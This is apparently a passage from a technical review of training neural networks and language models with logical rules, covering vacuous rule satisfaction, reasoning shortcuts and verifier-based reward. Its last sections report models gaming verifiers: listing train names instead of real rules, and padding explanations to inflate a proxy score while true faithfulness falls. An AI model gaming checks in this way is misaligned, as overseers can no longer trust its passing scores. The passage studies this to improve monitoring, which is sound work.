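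Three of the four kinds of object are neither blue nor circular. If the model gives one of these objects a 5% chance of being blue and a 5% chance of being a circle, the semantic loss is only 0.05, but its slope in p is still about 1.0, compared with 1.23 in the earlier example. The output layer shrinks the resulting gradient, but most of the data still pushes the network in the same direction, and the same network has to classify the blue circles. When He and colleagues reversed the rule to "if circle, then blue", the network got some of the shapes wrong, even though the shapes were labelled.

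Making the rule run both ways doesn't reliably help. "Blue if and only if circle" also holds when the model labels an object as neither blue nor a circle. He et al. completed their rules this way in a task about sums of digits. This lowered accuracy when some of the rules were missing, because the completed versions were no longer true.

Ignoring or down-weighting cases in which the loss is already small did help, since most of these are irrelevant to the rule. In a version of the sums task that used photographs instead of digits, with one labelled image per class, accuracy was 19.0% with the Reichenbach loss, 67.9% with semantic loss and 85.8% with the reweighted loss. The sums constrain the labels tightly, so correct answers for some images determine the others. On a task with weaker rules, such as "if it is a shark, it is a fish", the result with reweighting differed by less than one percentage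 point from the result with no rules. According to He and colleagues, the bias may not matter when the rules are complete and labels are plentiful.

### The missing sixes

The damage is easy to see in the blue-circle example. In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which checking the rule does not reveal the damage. They removed the labels from all the sixes in the MNIST training set and supplied one rule instead: if an image reads as a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees, it is a 6. Here P is "the rotated image is a 9" and Q is "the image is a 6".

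When the image is a real six, the model can satisfy the rule in two ways. It can learn to classify the image as a 6, as intended, or it can stop classifying the rotated image as a 9. The second way conflicts with what the model learns from the labelled nines, because the rotated image looks like a 9.

Li and colleagues compared training without the rule with six ways of adding it. The six were semantic loss, DL2, their own method, DeepProbLog, which joins a neural network to a probabilistic logic program, and two forms of a "primal-dual" method, which adjusts the weight of the rule during training. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs. Accuracy covers all ten digits, and the other columns cover only the sixes in the test set.

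| Training | Accuracy, all digits | Rule holds | Rotated image is not a 9 | Image is a 6 | Misread sixes that the rule flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 89.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 72.6 |
| Primal-dual, first form | 89.2 | 44.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 55.8 |
| Primal-dual, second form | 89.3 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 0.0 | 36.9 |
| DeepProbLog | 88.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
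| Semantic loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Li and colleagues | 98.8 | 98.9 | 49.7 | 97.7 | about 48 |

The last column is this report's own calculation. A six violates the rule when the model classifies the rotated image as a 9 but doesn't classify the original as a 6. The detection rate on sixes is the share flagged (100 minus the "rule holds" column) divided by the share misclassified (100 minus the "image is a 6" column).

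The model trained without the rule misread every six, and the rule would have flagged 72.6% of them, so anyone using it as a monitor would have noticed the problem quickly. After training with DL2, the model still misread every six, but the rule flagged only 8.7%. With semantic loss, it flagged 3.0%. This matches the worst case calculated in the previous section, in which training changes errors so that they pass the rule but corrects none of them. Overall accuracy with semantic loss also fell by about four points, perhaps because the model became less likely to classify anything as a 9.

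Li and colleagues' method fixed nearly all the errors, and the rule still flagged a little under half of the 2.3% of sixes that the model misread. That fraction is rough because it comes from dividing one small percentage by another. Even with this method, the premise weakened somewhat. The share of sixes for which the rotated image was "not a 9" rose from 27.4% without the rule to 49.7% with it, and the rule can't flag anything where the model has ruled out P.

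### A different set of digits

Li and colleagues then tested the same models on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, without retraining them. The last column is again this report's calculation.

| Training | Accuracy, all digits | Rule holds | Rotated image is not a 9 | Image is a 6 | Misread sixes that the rule flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 75.4 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 0.0 | 18.9 |
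| Primal-dual, first form | 73.7 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| Primal-dual, second form | 74.3 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepProbLog | 25.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 91.2 |
| DL2 | 69.9 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Semantic loss | 48.7 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 80.2 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 75.2 | about 5 |

Three of these models each satisfy the rule on 98.8% of sixes, so the pass rate alone can't distinguish them. Li and colleagues' model classifies 75.2% of the sixes correctly, while the models trained with DL2 and semantic loss classify none correctly. Among the sixes that pass the check, Li and colleagues' model misclassifies about 24%, and the other two misclassify all of them.

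The rule was already worse at detecting errors on these digits before any model was trained on it. It can reveal a wrong answer only if the model gets the linked answer right, and the model trained without the rule often failed to recognise a rotated USPS six as a 9. As a result, the rule flagged only 18.9% of that model's errors. Li and colleagues' model has the same problem here. It is the most accurate of the seven, but the rule flags only about one in twenty of its misread sixes.

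DeepProbLog is the exception. Its model classified few digits of any kind correctly on USPS, and most of its sixes violated the rule. Violations that training suppressed on one kind of data can evidently return on another, but the results for DL2 and semantic loss show that developers can't rely on this happening.

These detection rates depend on the tolerance for counting a condition as met, which Li and colleagues set at 0.01. If that tolerance is applied to a class probability, a rotated six to which the model assigns a 5% probability of being a 9 doesn't count as "not a 9". A monitor that checked only the model's top answer would flag fewer sixes, including for the model trained without the rule. The tables also leave out the other nine digits, so they give no false-alarm rate.

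The experiment is deliberately extreme because it includes no labelled sixes. Ordinary training therefore teaches the model that nothing is a 6, and the push towards Q almost vanishes for the reason given above. Xu and colleagues got large gains from semantic loss on the same digits with only ten labels per class, though with a different rule. The experiment shows how badly a constraint loss can mislead a model, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

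### Giving each part of the rule its own weight

Li and colleagues' remedy is to keep track of the parts of the rule separately. They write the rule as "not P, or Q" and give each part a cost, which measures how far it is from holding. For "or", the combined cost is

minimum over τ₁ and τ₂ of τ₁ × cost(not P) + τ₂ × cost(Q)

where τ₁ and τ₂ are weights that can't be negative and must add up to 1. For "and", training looks for the maximum instead. Li and colleagues call the weights *dual variables*. Training adjusts them along with the network, separately for different inputs, so they come to record which part of the rule each input satisfies.

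With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, simple losses would be 0.3 for "not P" and 0.9 for "Q". The weights start out equal, so the method pushes P down and Q up with the same strength, 0.5, whereas DL2 would push P down with 0.9 and Q up with 0.3. The weights then shift towards whichever part has the lower loss. For this input that is "not P", so the method still allows the model to satisfy the rule vacuously. For a rotated six that the model classifies with high confidence as a 9, the loss for "not P" stays high, because the labelled nines keep pulling p back up. Once the loss for "Q" is lower, the weight moves to "Q". This is probably why the method worked on the sixes, and Li and colleagues report that the weights did converge to the intended values for that class.

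The method's second advantage is that, once the weights have converged, a stricter rule never has a lower loss than a looser one, as Li and colleagues prove. A falling loss then means that the model is getting closer to satisfying the rule, which matters because training rarely brings the loss to zero. DL2 doesn't guarantee this ordering. Suppose two conditions, A and B, are 2 and 3 units away from holding. DL2 gives A alone a loss of 2 but gives "A or B" a loss of 6, even though "A or B" is easier to satisfy. With the dual variables, "A or B" has a loss of 2.

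They also replaced the fixed weight between the rule and the ordinary loss with one that adjusts during training. The comparisons test the changes together, so some of the improvement may come from the adjustable weight rather than the dual variables.

They tried the package on three more tasks:

- Reading handwritten formulas, where two operators such as + and × can't stand next to each other. The table gives the results with 2% of the training data labelled.
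- Predicting the shortest distance between points in a network of 15 points. The distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, and a detour through a third point can't be shorter.
- Classifying photographs into 100 classes in 20 groups, where the probability of each group must be 0 or 100%. The table gives the results for a ResNet50 network.

| Task and measure | Without the rule | DL2 | Li and colleagues |
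|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas: accuracy | 57.4% | 62.9% | 65.1% |
| Formulas: rule holds | 64.0% | 57.5% | 82.4% |
| Distances: mean squared error (lower is better) | 8.90 | 14.21 | 7.09 |
| Distances: rule holds | 43.9% | 65.3% | 69.0% |
| Photographs: accuracy | 46.6% | 45.3% | 56.0% |
| Photographs: rule holds | 48.5% | 78.4% | 87.2% |

Their method did best on both measures in every task. Semantic loss and DeepProbLog are missing from the comparison because neither was practical to run on these rules. When the labelled share rose to 5%, the method's advantage on formulas almost disappeared, with accuracy of 79.5% against 79.3% for DL2.

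The DL2 column is more useful to anyone who relies on a rule as a check. On formulas, the model became more accurate but broke the rule more often. On distances, it satisfied the rules much more often, but its squared error rose by 60%. Li and colleagues found that models trained with the existing methods tended to overfit the training graphs. The distance rules have no premise that a model could deny, so it can't satisfy them vacuously, but it can still satisfy both without being right by predicting the same distance for every pair of points.

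### Reporting how a rule holds

In the USPS table, three models have the same score for the whole rule, although one reads three-quarters of the sixes correctly and the other two read none. Their scores for the two parts of the rule distinguish the first model from the others. Anyone who trains a model on a rule of the form "if P then Q" can also report scores for each part with almost no extra work. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) does this. It reuses the test with the missing sixes, adds one with missing nines, and reports how often each part of the rule holds for the missing digit.

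Developers may not have the labels needed to pick out the sixes, but they can count how often P holds across all inputs before and after training. About a tenth of handwritten digits are sixes, so a model that reads them correctly should classify at least roughly a tenth of rotated images as nines. If the count collapses during training while the pass rate climbs, the model is probably satisfying the rule by predicting that P is false. A smaller fall is harder to interpret, because van Krieken and colleagues found that lowering P was usually correct. Developers therefore need an outside estimate of how common P is.

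Counting P and Q separately also assumes that the model's P and Q mean what the rule's author meant by them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies models that satisfy their rules with the concepts attached to the wrong labels. Both counts can look right in such a model.

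## Rules satisfied with the wrong concepts

In a *reasoning shortcut*, a model satisfies all its rules and predicts the right labels, but its intermediate concepts have the wrong meanings. Researchers study this mainly in neuro-symbolic predictors, which combine a neural network with explicit rules.

### A car that swaps pedestrians and red lights

A neuro-symbolic predictor first uses a network, the *concept extractor*, to turn an input such as a dashcam image into a probability for each of several concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light". Rules then derive the label from the concepts. Suppose the rule is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. If the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2 and "red light" 0.9, and the two are independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92.

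The training data usually contain only the labels, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. So the network has to learn what a red light is from images marked "stop" or "go".

Systems differ in how they use the rules. DeepProbLog applies them at every prediction, so its label can't contradict its concepts. With semantic loss, a separate layer predicts the label, and the rules only add a training penalty when the label and concepts are inconsistent. Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) train with a fuzzy-logic penalty, then use the rules again to choose the label.

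*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights. The table shows a network that swaps the two.

| In the scene | Concepts the network reports | Action under the rule | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop |
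| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop |

The four rows cover every possible scene, so no further training image of this kind could expose the swap.

### Why the training loss allows it

Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a concept extractor that reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training labels but doesn't match the true concepts. The training loss is therefore as low for a shortcut as for the intended solution, so longer training won't remove the shortcut.

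They also show how to count shortcuts. Write g for the true combination of concepts in an input, α(g) for the combination that the network reports, and β for the rules that turn a combination into a label. Assume that the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. If the network always reports one combination with certainty, the optimal solutions are the maps α for which

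β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The correct map is α(g) = g, and all the others are shortcuts. In the driving example, "neither" has to stay "neither", but each of the three combinations that mean "stop" can map to any of the three. That gives 3³ = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut maps all three combinations to "both a pedestrian and a red light".

The count depends on four conditions:

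- The rules. The more combinations give the same label, the more maps fit.
- The training data. Each combination that never occurs in the data removes a requirement on α.
- The loss. If it scores only the labels, it is equally low for every map that gets them right.
- The network's architecture, which determines which maps the network can learn at all.

Whether a model learns a shortcut can depend heavily on its architecture. Marconato and colleagues trained models to add two handwritten digits, using all 100 possible pairs, and kept 30 near-optimal models for each of three methods. Between 83% and 100% of the models learned a shortcut when one network processed both images together, but none did when the same network processed each image separately. This fix is easy for digits, which come in separate images, but harder for a pedestrian and a traffic light, which usually share one frame.

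Real tasks allow many shortcuts. BDD-OIA, a driving data set, has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which allow about two million combinations, but its four yes-or-no actions allow at most 16 labels. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), reports a theorem that an unrestricted network can get every label right while its concepts are arbitrarily wrong, unless each label fits only one combination of concepts.

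### Counting the readings of a digit sum

The smallest digit task in the 2023 experiments has three training sums: 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. The network gets the two images and the total, but not the digits. It processes each image separately, so it has one reading for each digit.

The readings of "0" and "1" must add up to 1, so the network reads "0" as either 0 or 1. Everything else follows from that choice:

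| Image shows | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Both readings fit all three sums, but the shortcut gets every digit wrong. With semantic loss, the models had F1 scores of 99.5 on the sums and 0.0 on the digits. F1 combines precision and detection rate, here on a scale from 0 to 100. DeepProbLog and LTN also scored 0.0 on the digits.

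A larger version, MNIST-EvenOdd, uses all ten digits but only eight sums: 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6, 4 + 8, 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9. Solving the equations gives six possible readings of the even digits and six of the odd ones, or 36 in total. The appendix to the 2023 paper gives 49, but a later count using a solver also found 36. One of these readings is correct and the other 35 are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps every digit with the one five away, so that, for example, 0 becomes 5 and 5 becomes 0. Every training sum pairs a digit below 5 with a digit of 5 or more, so one digit is always read as five too high and the other as five too low, and the errors cancel. Semantic loss scored 99.3 on these sums and 0.2 on the digits.

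### Symmetric rules

A set of rules has a *symmetry* if some rearrangement of the concepts turns every valid reading into another valid one. Swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" is a symmetry of the driving rule, because "pedestrian or red light" means the same as "red light or pedestrian". Takemura and colleagues use this idea to examine rules before training. They ask which assignments of concepts to the network's outputs satisfy all the rules, and call the rules shortcut-free if only the intended assignment does.

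In their first example, four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. One rule requires the first and last outputs to add up to 3, and another requires the same of the middle two. Only 0 with 3 and 1 with 2 make 3. Either pair can go to either rule, in either order, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments satisfy both rules.

Rules allow a shortcut if two concepts can be swapped without breaking any of them. Takemura and colleagues show that testing only for such swaps can miss other shortcuts. Suppose three outputs must each be one higher than the one before, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy the rules as well as 0, 1, 2 does. Finding simple conditions that guarantee only one assignment satisfies the rules remains an open problem.

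They therefore give the question to a logic solver:

1. The solver checks that the intended assignment satisfies every rule.
2. It excludes that assignment and searches for another.
3. If it finds none, the rules fix the concepts. Otherwise, each assignment it finds is a shortcut.

A second program repairs the rules by taking one of the shortcuts, picking an output that the shortcut matches to the wrong concept, and adding a rule that ties this output to the correct one. It repeats this until no shortcuts are left. In the example with eight assignments, tying the second output to 1 forces the third to be 2 and leaves two assignments. Tying the first output to 0 then leaves only the intended assignment.

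They ran both programs on eight benchmark tasks, five of which are in the table. In the third column, several outputs can share a concept, and in the fourth they can't. The repairs start from the third column.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if no two outputs share a concept | Rules added by the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half (four sums of the digits 0 to 4) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
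| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (visual patterns) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed after 100 rounds |

The check took about half a second even for the driving tasks, though the solver stopped counting at 10,000. Repair is harder. For BDD-OIA, the program had to add 21 rules for 21 outputs, so it fixed every concept individually. A rule that ties an output to its correct concept is a concept label, because someone has to know which images show a pedestrian. The non-digit tasks used only two to eight made-up examples each, and a full training set would rule out some of these shortcuts.

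### When the rule flags errors again

Suppose a network learns digits from labelled images and someone checks its readings against known sums. If it misreads only one digit of a pair, the sum is wrong and the rule always flags the pair. Training on the sums penalises these mistakes, but not mistakes that cancel out. A model that has learned a shortcut can therefore misread every digit without breaking the rule on the kind of data it was trained on. The rule then detects none of the wrong concepts, even if the rules are complete, the labels contain no errors and the data include every combination.

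The rule can detect errors again when digits appear in new combinations. The shortcut that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 has errors of +1, −1, −1 and +1. These cancel in the three training pairs and in 2 + 3, but not in the other six of the ten possible pairs. For example, 0 + 3 is read as 1 + 4, which gives 5 instead of 3. The shortcut in MNIST-EvenOdd that shifts every digit by five gives the right sum for half of the 100 ordered pairs and is off by ten for the other half. If all pairs were equally common, a monitor with access to the true sums would therefore flag 60% of pairs for the first shortcut and 50% for the second, although both misread every digit.

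Detecting errors in DeepProbLog requires the true sums, because it calculates its sum from its own readings of the digits, so the two always agree, whatever the images show. With semantic loss, a separate layer predicts the sum, and on unfamiliar data it may contradict the digits the model has read. A program could detect that violation without knowing the true sum.

A new task can also make the wrong concepts matter. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving the driving network into an ambulance, which in an emergency may pass a red light if nobody is on the road. A pedestrian steps out where there is no red light, but the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. That action is correct given those concepts, so checking them against the rules would not reveal the error to anyone who didn't know about the pedestrian.

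The same problem affects formal verification, in which a program tries to prove, for example, that a car always stops for pedestrians. If the proof relies on the network's own "pedestrian" concept, the proof may actually be about red lights. Explanations are unreliable too, since the car would report stopping for a red light when it had stopped for a person. But in the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts do no harm when people need only accurate labels that comply with the rules.

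### What the remedies cost

In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues tried several remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. *Reconstruction* adds a second network that redraws the image from the reported concepts, which discourages the model from reading different digits as the same one. An *entropy* penalty pushes the model to use all ten digits about equally often. They also supplied concept labels, but only for the digits 4 and 9. The table gives the F1 scores for the digits.

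| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

In theory, labels for 4 and 9 are enough. If the model reads 4 correctly, the sums determine the other even digits, and if it reads 9 correctly, they determine the other odd digits. In practice, the labels alone helped little. Gradient descent may not find the correct solution even when there is only one.

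Reconstruction failed because it rules out only the shortcuts that give two digits the same reading. That removes 34 of the 35, but the one that shifts digits by five survives because it gives every digit its own reading. In the driving example, reconstruction would cut the 27 maps to six, including the one that swaps pedestrians and red lights. Reconstruction also made the sums less accurate for two of the methods, with LTN's score falling from 98.1 to 76.3. The entropy penalty requires no extra data, but it pushes the model to use all concepts equally often, which is wrong if some are rare, as pedestrians are in most driving footage.

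Training on several tasks worked best. In the small digit task, a model using the shortcut reads 0 × 2 as 1 × 1, which gives 1 instead of 0, so training on products as well as sums rules the shortcut out. Models that learned both together scored between 98.3 and 99.8 on the digits with all three methods. Models trained on products alone scored only 37.6 to 78.1, partly because the 2 appears only in a product with 0, which is 0 however the model reads the 2. Using several tasks requires labels for a second task that uses the same concepts and breaks the symmetry of the first, and such a task may not exist.

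Marconato and colleagues had concept labels for all 16,000 BDD-OIA training frames, or about 336,000 yes-or-no answers. Training on these labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. An entropy penalty without concept labels gave scores of 48.1 on concepts and 72.1 on actions. Judged only on actions, both models trained without concept labels would have looked better than the one trained with them, despite their worse concepts. The labels didn't help with left turns, where many of them were wrong.

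### Differentiable logic programming

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, from July 2026, changes how the rules act on the network. Its method, MatLP, writes the rules as a matrix in which each column stands for a statement, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3", or for its negation. When the network's outputs break a rule, the matrix calculation makes an extra statement true when it should always be false, and the loss penalises this. The gradient is then meant to lead directly from the broken rule to the outputs responsible.

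The main test starts from MNIST-Half, with the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Three readings of the digits fit these sums. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading, and the remaining cases add sums that are strictly redundant. The table shows the percentage of test digits read correctly by MatLP, semantic loss and NeurASP, an older system that uses a logic solver during training.

| Training sums | Readings that fit | MatLP | NeurASP | Semantic loss |
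|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 3 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 19.1 |
| Plus 0 + 2 | 1 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 19.1 |
| Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 1 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 19.4 |
| Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 1 | 81.8 | 99.4 | 23.2 |
| Plus all three | 1 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 27.1 |

The 41.1% score with the original four sums is what a model would get if it read every 0 and 1 correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 wrongly, as both shortcuts do. The first addition to these sums leaves no shortcut, but MatLP still misread almost a third of the digits. It needed redundant sums to get the rest right, and NeurASP did better with fewer. DeepProbLog scored 0.2% in all five cases. Four of them have only one solution, so its failure there must come from the training and not from ambiguous rules.

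MatLP has a clearer advantage on the test with the missing sixes, where the model must learn the digit 6 from a rule about rotated nines. It correctly classified 92.3% of the sixes, and NeurASP classified none correctly. Another older system, DeepStochLog, reached 97.7% on this test but never got above 1% on MNIST-Half. MatLP was the only method that worked reasonably well on both tests. All the experiments used images of digits, so it is unclear how well MatLP would do on something like driving footage.

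On the USPS digits, MatLP's accuracy on sixes fell from 92.3% to 42.4%. It classified the rotated image as a 9 for only 2.5% of these sixes, so the rule detected at most about 4% of MatLP's errors on them.

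## Rules used as rewards in reinforcement learning

A constraint loss requires a differentiable version of the rule, and the version developers choose affects what the model learns. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each finished answer, so developers can use a compiler, proof checker or logic interpreter as the reward without rewriting it. But training still makes answers that pass the check more common, whether or not they are correct.

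### Verifiable rewards

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a language model writes several answers to a question. A program called a *verifier* scores each answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training then makes the passing answers more likely. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to the training recipe for Tülu 3, a family of open language models, and credit the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. Earlier methods scored answers with a second model trained on human judgements, like the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A verifier takes little compute and needs no human judgements, and developers have widely assumed that it is hard to fool.

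On an arithmetic question, the verifier can compare the model's answer with an answer key. Other tasks have many correct answers. For example, many different programs can sort a list. For these tasks, a logical check can test a property that every correct answer has. The check gives the same result every time for the same answer, and a violation still proves an error. But some wrong answers may have the property too. Accepting a wrong answer is a *false positive*, and rejecting a correct one is a *false negative*.

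Most of the experiments below use a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close relative. It compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58, so training makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. A wrong answer that passes gets the same +1.73 as a correct one. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

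### Trains that go east

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models 1,000 puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

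The usual verifier runs the model's rule on the trains in the puzzle and checks that every label is correct. Any correct rule passes, but so does "train0 goes east", which labels both trains correctly and is useless for any other train. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name in this way. Others wrote the list in the form of a rule, for example that a train goes east if it has car0_1 or one of several other named cars, which together cover all the eastbound trains.

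Helff and colleagues detect these answers by running the same rule on a copy of the puzzle in which the trains and cars have new names but the same colours and other features. If train0 becomes t1, "a train with a red car goes east" still works, but "train0 goes east" fails because no train has that name. They call an answer a shortcut if it passes the label check but fails the renaming check. The test requires only the model's answer, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

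Models trained without verifiable rewards, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, showed no shortcuts. The GPT-5 reasoning models did produce them, mostly on hard puzzles. Across all models, 40 shortcuts occurred at complexity levels 1 to 10 and 458 at levels 11 to 20. GPT-5 mini produced more shortcuts as its reasoning effort increased, with none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

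About three-quarters of the shortcuts came from one small model, GPT-5 nano, but shortcuts still increase with difficulty when it is excluded. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a real rule for 3% and used a shortcut on 74%. It would therefore score 77% on the label check alone, compared with about 50% for GPT-5 on either check.

The comparison between models is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-5, so Helff and colleagues presumed that it used verifiable rewards. Two Olmo-3 models, which are open and definitely had such training, produced no shortcuts. Olmo-3.1, which had more of it, produced 13.

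Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier between them. One copy got its reward from the label check. Its scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250, then the label score kept climbing while the renaming score levelled off. By the end, the two scores were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the copy rewarded by the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

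This is good evidence that rewarding the label check can teach a model to use shortcuts. But it all comes from one benchmark, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for other kinds of reasoning or for larger models.

### A task with an exact score

The renaming check is stricter than the label check, but it may also have gaps. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true score a program can calculate exactly. The task involves access policies, which decide whether an AI agent may take an action, such as sending an email. Each decision depends on ten features, including the user's role and whether the message contains passwords. There are 124,416 possible cases, few enough for the program to work out the decision in every one.

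A language model with 4 billion parameters is given a case, the policy and the decision, and generates a two-to-four-sentence explanation of the decision. A program then lists the features mentioned in the explanation. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever the other features are. A sufficient set is a minimal reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Suppose the policy blocks an email because the sender is an intern and the message contains passwords. "Intern" and "passwords" are a minimal reason. Adding the time of day keeps the set sufficient, even though the time did not affect the decision.

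The exact score, which Arunkumar and colleagues call faithfulness, combines two measures:

- *Precision* is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason.
- *Recall* is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites, using whichever minimal reason it matches best.

The combined score is an F1 score, with deductions for stating the wrong decision or writing too much. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.731 on policies it had not trained on. After 150 steps with the exact score as the reward, two runs reached 0.838 and 0.905, a mean of 0.871.

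They then trained the model on a simpler reward, which measures only how close the cited features come to being sufficient. By the end, the explanations scored 0.940 on this *sufficiency proxy*, but their true faithfulness had fallen to 0.667. In a second run, true faithfulness ended at 0.639. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The average number it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One late explanation cited eight features, only three of which mattered. It scored 1.00 on the proxy but 0.55 on the exact measure. The explanations got slightly shorter during training, so a monitor that looked for unusual length would have missed the padding.

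Every complete explanation is sufficient, but a good one must also leave out irrelevant features. The proxy rewards adding a missing feature and never penalises an irrelevant one, so the simplest way for a model to secure the reward is to cite every feature.

### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues tried several other verifiers and asked whether anyone could have predicted the results. Their audit needs no trained model. They write explanations whose cited features they know, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones, and score each with both the verifier and the exact measure. They calculate two quantities:

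- *Selection error* is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations with different true scores, counting a tie as half. It is 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a coin toss.
- A verifier is *optimistic* if its scores are too high on average, and pessimistic if they are too low.

Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

| Reward used in training | Selection error | Average scoring error | Faithfulness after training |
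|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Right decision stated | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
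| Some features merged into one | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model picks out the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The recall-only reward is also optimistic and has no penalty for irrelevant features, and it led to the same padding.

The *outcome-only* verifier, which checks only that the explanation states the right decision, failed differently. Nearly every explanation passed from the start, so all the answers in a group usually got the same reward and the model learned nothing on 137 of the 150 steps. Faithfulness ended at 0.714, within measurement error of its starting value. A perfect score from this verifier is therefore almost no evidence about the reasons given, before or after training.

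The last three verifiers in the table did little or no harm. The verifier with one rule missing gave scores far below the true ones, but it still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. GRPO depends mainly on the ranking within a group, so the low scores hardly mattered. The language-model judge was a useful test of the audit. Its inflated scores at the start of training led Arunkumar and colleagues to expect padding. But its selection error was low, and the model trained on it did about as well as those trained on the exact score.

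They conclude that optimistic verifiers are more dangerous, doing 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same amount of ranking error. That figure adjusts for the steps on which the model learned nothing. Without the adjustment, random errors on 15% of features reduced faithfulness about as much as the sufficiency proxy did, with nearly the same selection error. For anyone using the score as a check, the direction of the error matters more. The noisy verifier scored its model too low, while the sufficiency proxy gave a near-perfect score to a model that had become worse.

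### What failed to replicate

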